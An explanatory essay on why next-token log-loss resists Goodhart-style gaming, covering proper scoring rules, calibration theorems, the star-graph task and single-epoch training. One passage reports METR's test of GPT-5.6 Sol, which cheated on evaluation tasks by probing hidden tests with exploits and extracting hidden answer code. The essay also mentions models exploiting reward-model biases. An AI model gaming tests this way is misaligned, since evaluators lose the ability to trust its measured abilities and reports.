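# Why log-loss on next-token prediction resists Goodhart-style gaming

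## What does a language model minimise in pretraining, and what would gaming it mean?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train it in stages. In the first, called pretraining, the network predicts each token in an enormous body of existing text from the tokens before it. The training algorithm adjusts the network to lower its log-loss, or cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes two later stages, one that trains the model on instructions with suitable responses and one that rewards the responses people prefer. Much of what the finished model can do seems to come from pretraining. *Tracing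 LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026), citing earlier work on reasoning, holds that the later stages mostly raise the chance of a useful answer on the first attempt.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being informative once people optimise it. Developers have used whole data centres and trillions of tokens of text to reduce log-loss, yet a lower loss on unseen text still tends to indicate a better model. To determine whether this is luck or follows from how log-loss works, we need to specify exactly what training minimises and what it would mean to game it.

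### One training step

Jurafsky and Martin use the example phrase "So long and thanks for". The network reads these five words and computes a raw score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If the vocabulary had only four words, raw scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 would become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

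The next token in the corpus is "all", so the loss on this token is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it had been "that", the loss would have been −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. The loss depends only on the probability the model gave the real next token, so it makes no difference here how the model divided the remaining 0.56 among the other words. If the model had given the real token a probability of one, the loss would be zero. As that probability approaches zero, the loss grows without limit, so a confident mistake produces a very large loss.

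Because the logarithm is the natural one, the unit is the nat (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For a text of T predicted tokens the loss is the average:

L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(next token | all the tokens before it)

Researchers often report the loss as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.82 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.3, which is the uncertainty of a choice among 2.3 equally likely words. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,000 and a loss of 10.8 nats. Both measures depend on how the text is split into tokens, so Jurafsky and Martin advise comparing perplexities only between models that split it the same way.

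Training then updates the network's weights, the very large set of adjustable numbers it contains. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, and gradient descent moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the average loss over a batch of text. The slope of the loss with respect to a token's raw score is the predicted probability minus one for the real token, and the predicted probability for every other token. In the example, the slope is -0.56 for "all", so the step pushes its score up, and 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 for the other three, so the step pushes their scores down. If the same context turns up many times with different continuations, these pushes balance only when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies. This reflects what statisticians call strict propriety, which means that a forecaster's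 expected score is best only when the forecaster reports the true probabilities.

At the next position, the context is "So long and thanks for all", even if the model had favoured "the" over "all". Training builds the context from the real text rather than the model's own guesses, a practice called teacher forcing. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (Fahes, Schmid and Arnab, 2026) describes it as the implicit standard for language models built on the transformer, today's usual network design, and traces it to work of the 1980s by Jordan and by Williams and Zipser. Teacher forcing has a large practical advantage. Because the whole text exists beforehand, the network can score every position in parallel, with a mask that hides later tokens from each prediction. When people use a finished model to write, each token the model picks becomes part of the context for the next prediction. An early mistake can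 therefore make all the later predictions worse, whereas in pretraining it adds to the loss at its own position and leaves the later contexts unchanged.

The step directly lowers the training loss, which is the average loss over text in the corpus. Developers care about it because they regard the corpus as a sample from a data distribution, a probability distribution over text that would also produce other, similar documents. The population loss is the expected loss on new text from that distribution. Developers estimate it by setting some text aside and computing the held-out loss on it. They also partly shape the data distribution, because the model learns to predict the text that remains after they filter it. Jurafsky and Martin report that most of the text comes from the web, and that developers then remove boilerplate and duplicates and use classifiers to drop pages that look low-quality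 or toxic.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people use it for control. The better-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with that rewording and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with popularising it. Both versions are useful warnings, but neither gives a mechanism, and without one it is hard to tell whether a given measure is at risk.

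Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and they distinguish four kinds. In their set-up, a system can be in various states s. A regulator cares about a goal G(s) but does not know it well enough to act on it, and so uses a metric M(s) instead. In the simplest case, the regulator picks a threshold c and allows only the states with M(s) ≥ c. This is selection, which discards some states without altering how G and M are connected. The regulator may also intervene by changing something in the system, which can change the connection between G and M.

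For a language model, a state is one setting of the weights, and the metric is negative log-loss, so higher is better. Training moves the weights towards settings that score higher.

The four mechanisms come from an earlier post by Scott Garrabrant, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which illustrates each of them with basketball.

Regressional Goodhart happens because a proxy is a noisy measure of the goal, so selecting for a high proxy value selects partly for the goal and partly for the difference between the proxy and the goal. For example, height helps in basketball, but the best player when Garrabrant was writing was only 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not be as good.

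Extremal Goodhart occurs because a relation between proxy and goal that held in ordinary cases may fail where the proxy is extreme. Height generally helps in basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, would have struggled to play at all. His height came from a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For example, a person who wants to be taller notices that tall people tend to be good at basketball, and so starts practising it.

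Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with their own reasons to raise the proxy in ways that don't advance the regulator's goal. For example, aspiring professionals who know that recruiters look at height might lie about theirs.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, suggests that the variants of Goodhart's law tend to appear in order as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. It adds that extremal failures may give little or no warning, because weak optimisation stays inside the range where the proxy works. If this is right, the good record of log-loss so far cannot by itself settle whether it resists gaming, and each variant needs a separate argument.

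### What gaming takes

A case from June 2026 shows a score failing in practice. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR detected more cheating than it had found in any public model tested in the same software harness. Cheating here means raising the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies, instead of solving the task. In one task, the model packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

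The measured horizon then depended almost entirely on bookkeeping. With cheating attempts marked as failures, METR's usual rule, the estimate was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. With the attempts thrown out it was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. With the attempts counted as successes it passed 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. From other benchmark results and the long-run trend it judged that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art, which is a reason to doubt the largest figure in particular. (OpenAI had to review and approve the post before publication; METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions.)

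Two conditions had to hold for the score to mislead in this way. First, a higher score had to be possible without more of what METR wanted to measure. It was, because an answer copied from hidden code can pass the same check as one worked out from scratch. Second, the optimiser had to be able to reach that higher score. It could, because a model that could run code in the test environment could access the hidden material. In Manheim and Garrabrant's notation, there must be a state s′ with M(s′) > M(s) and G(s′) ≤ G(s), and the optimising process must have some path from s to s′.

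A defence can work on either condition. A basketball club that asks applicants for their height gives them a reason to lie. If the club measures them itself, lying no longer helps, so that path is blocked. The gap between height and talent remains, and a tall, clumsy applicant still gets through. Other defences would narrow the gap, for instance by having the club watch applicants play.

The first condition also comes in degrees. Majka and El-Mhamdi treat optimisation as looking only at cases where the metric exceeds some bar, and then raising the bar. They ask what happens to the expected value of the goal, and whether goal and metric stay correlated among the cases that remain. This gives four grades:

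| Grade | What happens as the bar rises |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Metric and goal stay correlated, and the goal heads for its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation fades to zero, but the goal still heads for its maximum |
| Weak | The expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The goal heads for its minimum |

The benign grade meets Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of a Goodhart effect, since the statistical relationship collapses, but someone who kept optimising the metric would still get everything they wanted. A Goodhart effect is thus a slightly broader notion than gaming, because a metric can lose its ability to rank the very best candidates without leading anyone to a bad result. The worry about log-loss is mainly about the weak and strong grades.

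As for the second condition, the optimiser in METR's test was a model acting inside the test environment. In a pretraining step, the optimiser is gradient descent, which can change only the weights. But people also influence the loss. Developers choose the corpus, the filters and the network design, often by comparing held-out losses, and strangers write the web pages that end up in the corpus. An account of how log-loss might fail has to cover these people as well as the algorithm. The later stages of training raise a different problem, because reinforcement learning there optimises a learned reward. Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that the most notable cases of reward hacking have appeared in reinforcement learning.

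### Three goals for one score

We have not yet specified the goal G. Whether log-loss fails as a proxy depends on what it is a proxy for, and people who disagree about log-loss often have different goals in mind.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) distinguishes three things in machine learning generally: the finite sample on which a model trains, the population of situations it meets after deployment, and what the developer intended. Language models need one more distinction, because the text that developers gather for the corpus comes from different places than the text a model meets in use. For example, according to Jurafsky and Martin, C4, a well-known corpus of web text, seems to consist largely of patents, Wikipedia and news sites, whereas few people write to a chatbot in the style of a patent.

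This leaves three goals. The matching goal is that the model's probabilities match the data distribution. The deployment goal is that the model predicts well on the text it encounters in use. The usefulness goal is that the model is capable and truthful, which is what most people mean when they ask whether one model is better than another.

An invented example shows how much predicting text can differ from stating facts. Goldfish can remember things for months, but many people believe their memory lasts three seconds. Suppose that in the data distribution the words "A goldfish can remember things for about three" continue with "seconds" nine times out of ten and with "months" once. Model A matches these frequencies, assigning 0.9 to "seconds" and 0.1 to "months". Model B assigns 0.1 to "seconds" and 0.9 to "months", which is closer to the facts. On this token A has an average loss of 0.33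 nats and B has 2.08, so training will push any model towards A's predictions.

Whether the loss has gone wrong depends on the goal. Under the matching goal it has not, because A has the distribution exactly right and B has it badly wrong. Under the deployment goal, it depends on who uses the model. In a course on animal behaviour, where the readings might say "months" seven times out of ten, A would average 1.64 nats and B only 0.76, so the model with the better pretraining score would be the worse predictor. Under the usefulness goal, the better score looks like a defect, because someone who asks A the question and takes the most likely continuation would be misinformed.

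To achieve a low loss, a model must also predict text that gets the matter right, such as a paper in a biology journal, so it needs the correct answer as well as the popular one. A's tendency to continue the sentence with "seconds" is therefore poor evidence that A lacks the knowledge, since the sentence may just resemble text in which people repeat the myth.

Jurafsky and Martin point out that the same training that teaches a model that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own* can also teach it to expect "he" after "The professor said that", and that nothing in the training algorithm enforces truth. *PretrainRL* (2026), which proposes reinforcement learning as a remedy for factual errors, traces many of them to the corpus, because a model that fits the data distribution also picks up its imbalances, including how often each fact appears. Filtering the corpus changes the text the model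 learns to match, but matching that text is still a different goal from being useful. Jurafsky and Martin report that models trained on text without toxic passages are somewhat less toxic but also worse at recognising toxicity.

Maier and colleagues are much more pessimistic about proxies in general. They argue that nobody can fully translate a developer's intent into a formula, that training on a finite sample opens a further gap whatever the formula, and that under strong enough optimisation such gaps plausibly lead to the strong form of Goodhart's law by default. They apply this argument to all machine learning, including pretraining. The failure to capture intent counts against log-loss as a proxy for usefulness, but it matters little for the matching goal, which requires only agreement with a distribution over text. The finite sample is a problem for all three goals, since even a developer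 who wanted only to match the data distribution has to work from the documents that happened to be collected.

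## Why can no other prediction beat the true probabilities?

Suppose a developer could measure the population loss exactly. Could any prediction get a lower loss than the true probabilities? If so, a model could game log-loss even with unlimited text. Answering this question first makes the finite sample easier to deal with.

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the problem of gaming forecast scores to Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". In 1956 McCarthy was the first to state clearly the condition such a score must meet, called propriety, which is that no report has a better expected score than the honest one. Log-loss is strictly proper, which means that every other report has a worse expected score, and this can be proved in a few lines.

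### Entropy plus divergence

For example, the next token after "She poured herself a cup of" might be "tea" with probability 0.7, "coffee" with 0.2 and "water" with 0.1 in the data distribution. A model that assigns exactly these probabilities has a loss of 0.357 nats when the next token is "tea", 1.609 when it is "coffee" and 2.303 when it is "water". Its expected loss, the average of these losses weighted by their probabilities, is 0.802 nats.

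If the model overstates the probability of "tea" and reports 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, its loss on "tea" drops to 0.105 nats. Since "tea" comes seven times in ten, this lowers the average loss by 0.176 nats. But the loss on "coffee" rises to 2.996 nats, which adds 0.277 to the average, and "water" adds another 0.069. The expected loss goes up to 0.972 nats.

The same thing happens with any other report. Write qᵢ for the true probability of token i and pᵢ for the reported one. The expected loss splits into two parts:

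−Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ = −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ + Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

The part −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ is the entropy of the true probabilities. It doesn't contain p at all, so nothing the model does can change it. The part Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from the data distribution to the model. To show that it is never negative, we need only the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1:

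−KL = Σ qᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) ≤ Σ qᵢ(pᵢ/qᵢ − 1) = Σ pᵢ − Σ qᵢ = 0

The last step holds because both sets of probabilities add up to one. The two sides are equal only when pᵢ = qᵢ for every token, so only the honest report reaches the minimum. In the example, the entropy is 0.802 nats, and the exaggerated report has a divergence of 0.171.

The average entropy over all contexts in the data distribution is the entropy floor, and the average divergence is the excess loss. The floor can be high. On a record of fair coin flips, for example, no model, however large, can have an expected loss below ln 2, or 0.693 nats, per flip. A loss figure alone therefore doesn't show how much room for improvement is left.

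This makes it hard to compare losses on different texts. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, explain that forecasters' scores are directly comparable only for the same set of situations, because some weather is harder to predict. Atmospheric scientists tried to correct for this with skill scores, which measure how far a forecast has moved from a reference forecast towards a perfect one. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, so this correction can make a score gameable again. We can compare two language models on the same held-out text (split into the same tokens) without it, because the floor is the same for both and cancels when we subtract one loss from the other.

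### From one token to a whole text

The proof covers one token in one context, but the chain rule of probability extends it to whole texts. A model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each token given the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the loss on the text is the sum of the token losses. If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, it gives the text a probability of 0.36. The token losses are about 0.693, 0.223 and 0.105, and their sum is −ln 0.36, or about 1.022.

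The summed token loss is therefore the log-loss on the whole text. Its expected value is again an entropy plus a KL divergence, this time between two distributions over complete texts. In *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) use the chain rule to show that a model with the right conditional probabilities at every step also has the right probability for every text. Waghmare and Ziegel show more generally that, under a strictly proper score, a conditional forecast achieves the best expected score if and only if it matches the true conditional distribution in essentially every context that occurs.

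A model therefore can't gain by predicting badly at one position to make later positions easier, because teacher forcing keeps the later contexts fixed, as long as the model's predictions don't influence the text that people write. The theorem doesn't constrain what the model predicts in contexts that never occur in the data distribution, because those contexts add nothing to the expected loss. A user might well type such a context, which is one way a model can meet the goal of matching the data distribution without meeting the goal of deployment.

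### A score that favours exaggeration

A scoring rule can easily fail to be strictly proper. Suppose developers scored the model by the probability it gave to the token that came, so that 0.7 on "tea" earned 0.7 points whenever "tea" came. A model that reported the true probabilities would earn 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54 points on average. A model that put all its probability on "tea" would average 0.70 points, because "tea" comes seven times in ten. Training on this score would push the model towards certainty about the most likely token, and the score would rise as the match with the data distribution got worse. Both conditions for gaming hold here, because a better score is available without a better match and gradient descent can reach it.

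Plain accuracy, which awards a point whenever the model's most likely token is the one that comes next, has a milder defect. Reporting the true probabilities earns 0.70 on average, but so does reporting complete certainty about "tea". Accuracy is therefore proper, since no prediction beats the true probabilities, but not strictly proper, since other predictions can tie with them.

The exaggerating score can also arise in reinforcement learning, when a developer gives a model one point for each correct answer and the model picks its answers at random according to its own probabilities. The model's expected reward is then the probability it places on the correct answer, so its best policy is always to give the most likely answer. A user may be happy with this, but the model's probabilities no longer show how often it is right.

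Brier's score repairs the defect by doubling the probability of the outcome and subtracting the sum of the squares of all the reported probabilities, which is a charge for concentration. The spherical score divides the probability of the outcome by the square root of the same sum. Both are strictly proper. In the tea example the expected scores are:

| Report for tea, coffee, water | Log-loss (lower is better) | Probability of the outcome | Brier score | Spherical score |
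|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 (honest) | 0.802 | 0.540 | 0.540 | 0.735 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.972 | 0.645 | 0.475 | 0.714 |
| 1, 0, 0 | infinite | 0.700 | 0.400 | 0.700 |

### Locality

Log-loss is one of several strictly proper scores. One reason developers train language models on it is that it is local, meaning it depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The Brier and spherical scores also depend on how the model divided the remaining probability among the other tokens. Shao and colleagues cite a 1979 proof by Bernardo that any score that is both proper and local must be the logarithmic score, apart from a scaling factor and an added amount that doesn't depend on the forecast.

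Suppose a prediction scores f(p) when it gave probability p to the token that occurred. For the true probabilities to score best, moving a small amount of probability from one token to another must not improve the expected score. This requires q·f′(q) to be the same for every token, where q is the token's true probability, and only a multiple of the logarithm (plus a constant) has that property. The score that rewards exaggeration has f(p) = p and f′ = 1, so the product is 0.7 for "tea" and 0.1 for "water", and moving probability from "water" to "tea" raises the expected score.

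Locality also makes the score easier to compute. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. A Brier score over whole texts requires the squared probability of every possible text, while log-loss requires only the probability of the observed text. Shao and colleagues avoided this problem by applying the Brier and spherical scores token by token, so that each sum covers only the vocabulary. By the chain rule, the true distribution over texts still minimizes the expected loss.

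Du (2021), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, makes a further argument for locality from weather forecasting. The continuous ranked probability score, a strictly proper score for numerical forecasts, is better when the outcome is near the middle of the forecast distribution, even if the forecast gave that outcome little probability. A forecaster who expected either a very cold day or a very warm one could therefore score well on a mild day. Du recommends that every evaluation of probabilistic forecasts include the logarithmic score.

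In experiments from 2024, Shao and colleagues also trained translation and summarisation models from scratch on three datasets, once with each score. The models were small by today's standards. On all three datasets, those trained with the logarithmic score converged fastest and gave the best results, followed by those trained with the spherical score and then the Brier score. Shao and colleagues suggest that the logarithmic score has larger gradients early in training, which would speed up the start. They also note that the learning rates and other settings came from earlier work that had used the logarithmic score. Tuning those settings for the Brier score might close some of the gap, so the results are only modest evidence that log-loss is the better training signal.

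### Samples of the target instead of a judge

In many applications of machine learning, a model is trained on scores from a judge, and those scores only approximate the goal. A reward model, for instance, is a second network that estimates how much people would like an answer. If it overrates long answers, the model in training can earn reward by rambling. Collecting more scores from the same judge won't help, because its bias doesn't average out.

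The target of the matching goal is the data distribution, and each next token in the corpus is a draw from it, so no such judge is involved. A single draw is noisy. One time in ten the next token is "water", and then a model that predicts the true probabilities has a worse loss than one that gave "water" more probability. But the noise doesn't favour any particular wrong prediction, and over many draws the average loss approaches the entropy plus the divergence.

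In Manheim and Garrabrant's notation, let the goal G be the negative of the KL divergence and the metric M the negative of the population loss. Then:

M = G − entropy floor

The floor on the loss is a constant that no setting of the weights can change. So no optimiser, however powerful, can find a state with a higher metric and a lower goal. Even the benign grade of Goodhart's law in Majka and El-Mhamdi's scheme is impossible here, because the metric and the goal stay perfectly correlated as the threshold on the metric rises.

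This result is strong but narrow. It applies to the population loss, which developers can only estimate from finite samples, and it uses KL divergence to measure how closely the model matches the true probabilities. It also does not guarantee that the model is useful. In the goldfish example, the model that repeats the three-second myth has a divergence of zero.

### Calibration without perfection

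Strict propriety only describes what happens at the entropy floor, which no real model reaches. A model above the floor could in principle have any sort of error. Calibration is a useful property that still holds under fairly weak conditions. A forecaster is calibrated if, for instance, it rains on 40% of the days when they give rain a 40% chance. This is much weaker than matching the true probabilities, since someone who forecasts the yearly average every day is calibrated but nearly useless.

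Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that, for yes-or-no predictions under a strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if post-processing cannot lower its expected loss. Post-processing means replacing each stated probability with another according to a fixed rule. Suppose that events to which a model gives 70% happen only 60% of the time. Its average loss on them is 0.696 nats, and replacing every 0.7 with 0.6 lowers this to 0.673. No such rule can lower a calibrated model's expected loss, because each probability it gives is already the true frequency among the cases where it gives that probability.

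It is unrealistic to expect that no rule at all could improve a neural network's predictions, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove a version for approximate calibration that considers only rules that never change the output abruptly. For log-loss, the rule acts on the raw score, before the network converts it into a probability. Twice the square of the calibration error is then at most the amount by which the best such rule could reduce the loss. If that rule would reduce the loss by no more than 0.0002 nats, the calibration error (on their smoothed measure) is at most 0.01, though the model's loss may still be far above the entropy floor.

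The condition can fail for logistic regression. In one example, half the cases are "no", with measurements spread evenly between −1 and 3 for the "yes" half and between −3 and 1 for the "no" half. The true probability of "yes" is therefore 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these steps. The curve with the lowest log-loss is badly miscalibrated, even though logistic regression could have given a constant forecast of 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated. Reshaping the curve would lower the loss further, but logistic regression can't represent the reshaped curve.

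A deep network has more freedom, since a few extra layers can apply a gentle rule. Błasiok and colleagues suspect that training a good network long enough uses up these easy gains, though they call this informal and speculative. Calibration on new data requires that no rule lowers the loss on new data, which a low training loss doesn't guarantee. Older image classifiers, for example, fitted small training sets almost perfectly but were overconfident on new images.

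Calibration over single tokens is of limited use for a language model. When asked for the capital of France, a model may reply "Paris" or "It's Paris", so the probability of the token "It" is a poor measure of the model's confidence in the city. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, November 2025) extends the theory to the meaning of answers. The paper groups all possible replies to a question by meaning and defines the model's confidence as the total probability of the most likely meaning. If the model is calibrated, its most likely answer should be right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%.

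They prove that the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment based on that confidence alone would lower the model's log-loss on the same questions. Each adjustment here raises or lowers the probability of every wording of the model's most likely answer to a question, depending only on its confidence on that question.

The theorem doesn't show that real models meet the condition. Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that pretraining makes any adjustment that the network can easily learn. The relevant adjustment has to begin with the first token of the reply, so it is easy to learn only if the network can already predict, from the question alone, which answers it is likely to give. The researchers prove weaker forms of parts of this argument and acknowledge that several steps still lack formal proof.

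To test the idea, they ran more than 650 evaluations on models with about half a billion to 70 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. For each question, they drew 50 replies and had another language model sort them by meaning, or extracted the final answer where the format allowed it. Base models, which have had only pretraining, were well calibrated in nearly all cases when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. This was true even of models with fewer than a billion parameters, and base models that answered more accurately did not tend to be better calibrated.

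Calibration often broke down in the two situations where their theory offers no guarantee. Many models trained further on instructions and preferences were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the base model and a version trained on example answers with log-loss were better calibrated than a version that had also learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This agrees with the arithmetic of the exaggerating score, which rewards certainty. Base models also lost their calibration on mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning before the answer. They were underconfident, because the most common answer was almost always right but made up only a weak plurality of the 50 replies. A model can't easily predict its answer before it has worked through the problem. In a separate test with base models of five sizes, those that could more easily learn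 to predict their own spread of answers were also better calibrated.

The questions must also resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect models to be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The goldfish question is similar to these.

### Ranking models that fall short

All strictly proper scores rank the same forecast as best, but they can rank two flawed forecasts differently. Waghmare and Ziegel note that these differences can persist even with unlimited data, and that no choice of score avoids them. Du makes the same point about competing forecast systems.

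If the true probabilities of tea, coffee and water are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a model that predicts 0.7, 0.299 and 0.001 is exactly right about tea but gives water almost no chance. A model that predicts 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 is somewhat wrong about all three. The second model does better on log-loss, with an excess loss of 0.085 nats against 0.380 for the first. The first does better on the Brier score, with an excess of 0.020 against 0.060. The rankings differ because log-loss is far more sensitive to near-zero probabilities for things that do happen. That sensitivity is useful to someone who needs to know whether a rare event is possible, but not to someone who only ever orders the most likely drink.

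Shao and colleagues found a conflict of this kind in their fine-tuning experiments. They took an English–German translation model trained with log-loss and continued its training with the Brier or the spherical score. Translation quality, measured by overlap with human reference translations (BLEU), rose from 27.61 to 28.01 with the Brier score and 28.07 with the spherical score. Both new scores also improved, while the logarithmic score got significantly worse. The gains were larger for LLaMA-7B, a general language model from 2023, whose English–German translation rose from 25.42 to about 29 points when they replaced log-loss in its instruction training. For the larger LLaMA-13B, the gain on the same task was under half a point.

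A better translator thus had a worse log-loss. But the translations came from beam search, which looks for a highly probable output and ignores the rest of the distribution, and BLEU measured only that output. The result is evidence that log-loss can misrank imperfect models on usefulness. It isn't evidence against log-loss as a measure of excess loss, since the fine-tuned models did match the distribution less well in that sense. Shao and colleagues conclude that evaluators should look at several scores together.

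### What a small average can hide

Log-loss is an average over tokens, and some tokens matter much more than others. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) built a task in which almost all the difficulty is in a single token. The task uses a star-shaped graph, with several arms extending from a central node. The model reads a list of all the connections, together with the centre and a goal node at the end of one arm, and must write out the path from the centre to the goal. An easy method is to start at the goal, follow the connections back to the centre and reverse the path.

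With teacher forcing, the model can avoid most of this work. Given the first node of the correct arm, it can find each later node by looking up one connection in the list. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The lookup works for every token except the first, where the model has to choose an arm. Both a transformer and Mamba, a different network design, failed on new graphs of the same type as the training graphs.

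Suppose there are five arms, each with five nodes beyond the centre. A model that has learned only the lookup gives each possible first node a probability of 0.2, so its loss on that token is ln 5, or 1.609 nats. Its loss on the other four tokens is almost zero, so the average is only 0.32 nats per token. In a document of 1,000 tokens, the same mistake would add only 0.0016 nats to the average. Yet the model finds the right path only one time in five, which is no better than chance.

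A model that spreads the same total loss evenly, giving each correct token a probability of about 0.72, also averages 0.32 nats. But its most likely token is always the correct one, so a user who takes the most likely token at each step gets the right path every time. Measuring calibration doesn't reveal the problem either. The guessing model is perfectly calibrated, since each arm is correct one time in five, while the model that always finds the path is underconfident.

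The guessing model has failed to learn the task, but it hasn't gamed the score, because a model that solved the task would score better. The graph fully determines the path, so the entropy floor is zero and all 1.609 nats are excess loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that, by the chain rule, some next-token predictor represents the correct solution, but they claim that training may not find it. According to *Looking beyond the next token* (2025), training is difficult because the lookup makes the later tokens so easy that the crucial early decision gets too little gradient signal.

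Their objection differs from a more familiar one about errors that build up as a model writes. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a text of 200 tokens contains at least one error more than 86% of the time. That criticism assumes the model has learned good next-token predictions, and a program that checked its work and backtracked might correct the errors. In the star-graph task, such a program wouldn't help because the model's next-token predictions are bad.

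Bachmann and Nagarajan blamed the failure on teacher forcing. *The Factorization Curse* (2024), which compared several training methods on the task, also attributes it at least partly to teacher forcing. Bachmann and Nagarajan proposed having the model predict the whole path without seeing any of it. This helped in some settings, but *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that it did not work consistently.

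Frydenlund (2025) later disputed this diagnosis in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*. He confirmed that a small transformer fails the original task even on graphs of nine nodes, but found several small changes that let the same kind of model learn it while still predicting next tokens with teacher forcing. These included hiding or replacing some of the earlier path tokens during training, mixing graphs of different sizes, and sometimes asking for a node partway along the arm instead of its end. Some of these changes leave the Clever Hans cheat fully available, so the cheat can't be the whole explanation for the failure.

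Frydenlund's own explanation is that the original training set contains only the hardest version of the task, so the model can't practice on easier ones, such as tracing an arm back over two connections before tracing it back over four. He also doubts that the task is about planning. In some experiments, the model first had to pair the start of each arm with its end, which required following connections but not choosing an arm. It learned the task in just 4 of 80 runs.

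Frydenlund's remedies stop working as the graphs get larger, and he cites other researchers who found similar problems on more general graphs. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected that story-writing would fail in the same way, since an author may need to know the ending before writing the beginning, but they did not test this. Frydenlund thinks it unlikely because such minor changes remove the failure, though he also tested only artificial graphs. Ordinary text contains problems of many sizes, including easy ones, which he says the star graphs lack.

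## Why is training loss close to held-out loss when each text is read once?

Strict propriety concerns the expected loss over the data distribution, but training uses a finite corpus, on which some predictors have a lower loss than the true probabilities. The extreme case is a lookup table that stores every document and gives all the probability to whichever token came next. Its training loss would be close to zero because long contexts rarely occur twice, but it would be useless on new text. For example, if the corpus contains "She poured herself a cup of" only once, followed by "tea", the table gives "tea" a probability of 1, and its loss is infinite whenever a new text continues with "coffee".

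Strict propriety favours the table here, because the best report under a strictly proper score matches the frequencies in whatever text the score is averaged over. "Tea" follows seven times in ten in the data distribution, but one time out of one in this corpus. Aitchison (2024), in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*, points out that the network with the lowest possible training loss has no uncertainty left about the text it trained on. Such a network overfits, meaning that it fits the peculiarities of a sample at the expense of new cases. Training loss therefore meets the first condition for gaming, since a model can score better without matching the data distribution better. Whether gradient descent can reach that score depends on how often training repeats the same text.

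### Scoring each batch before learning from it

In single-epoch training, the network goes through the corpus once (an epoch is one full pass). Consider the weights at the start of some step. They depend on their random starting values and on the batches from earlier steps. The next batch is a fresh draw from the data distribution, so the current weights carry no information about which documents it contains. The training program computes the loss on this batch with the current weights, and only afterwards changes them. If we average over all the batches that might have come next, we get:

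E[batch loss | current weights] = population loss of the current weights

In a single-epoch run, the program scores each batch before training on it, so the batch is in effect held-out text at that point and has had no influence on the weights. The batch loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of the population loss, just as the loss on held-out text is.

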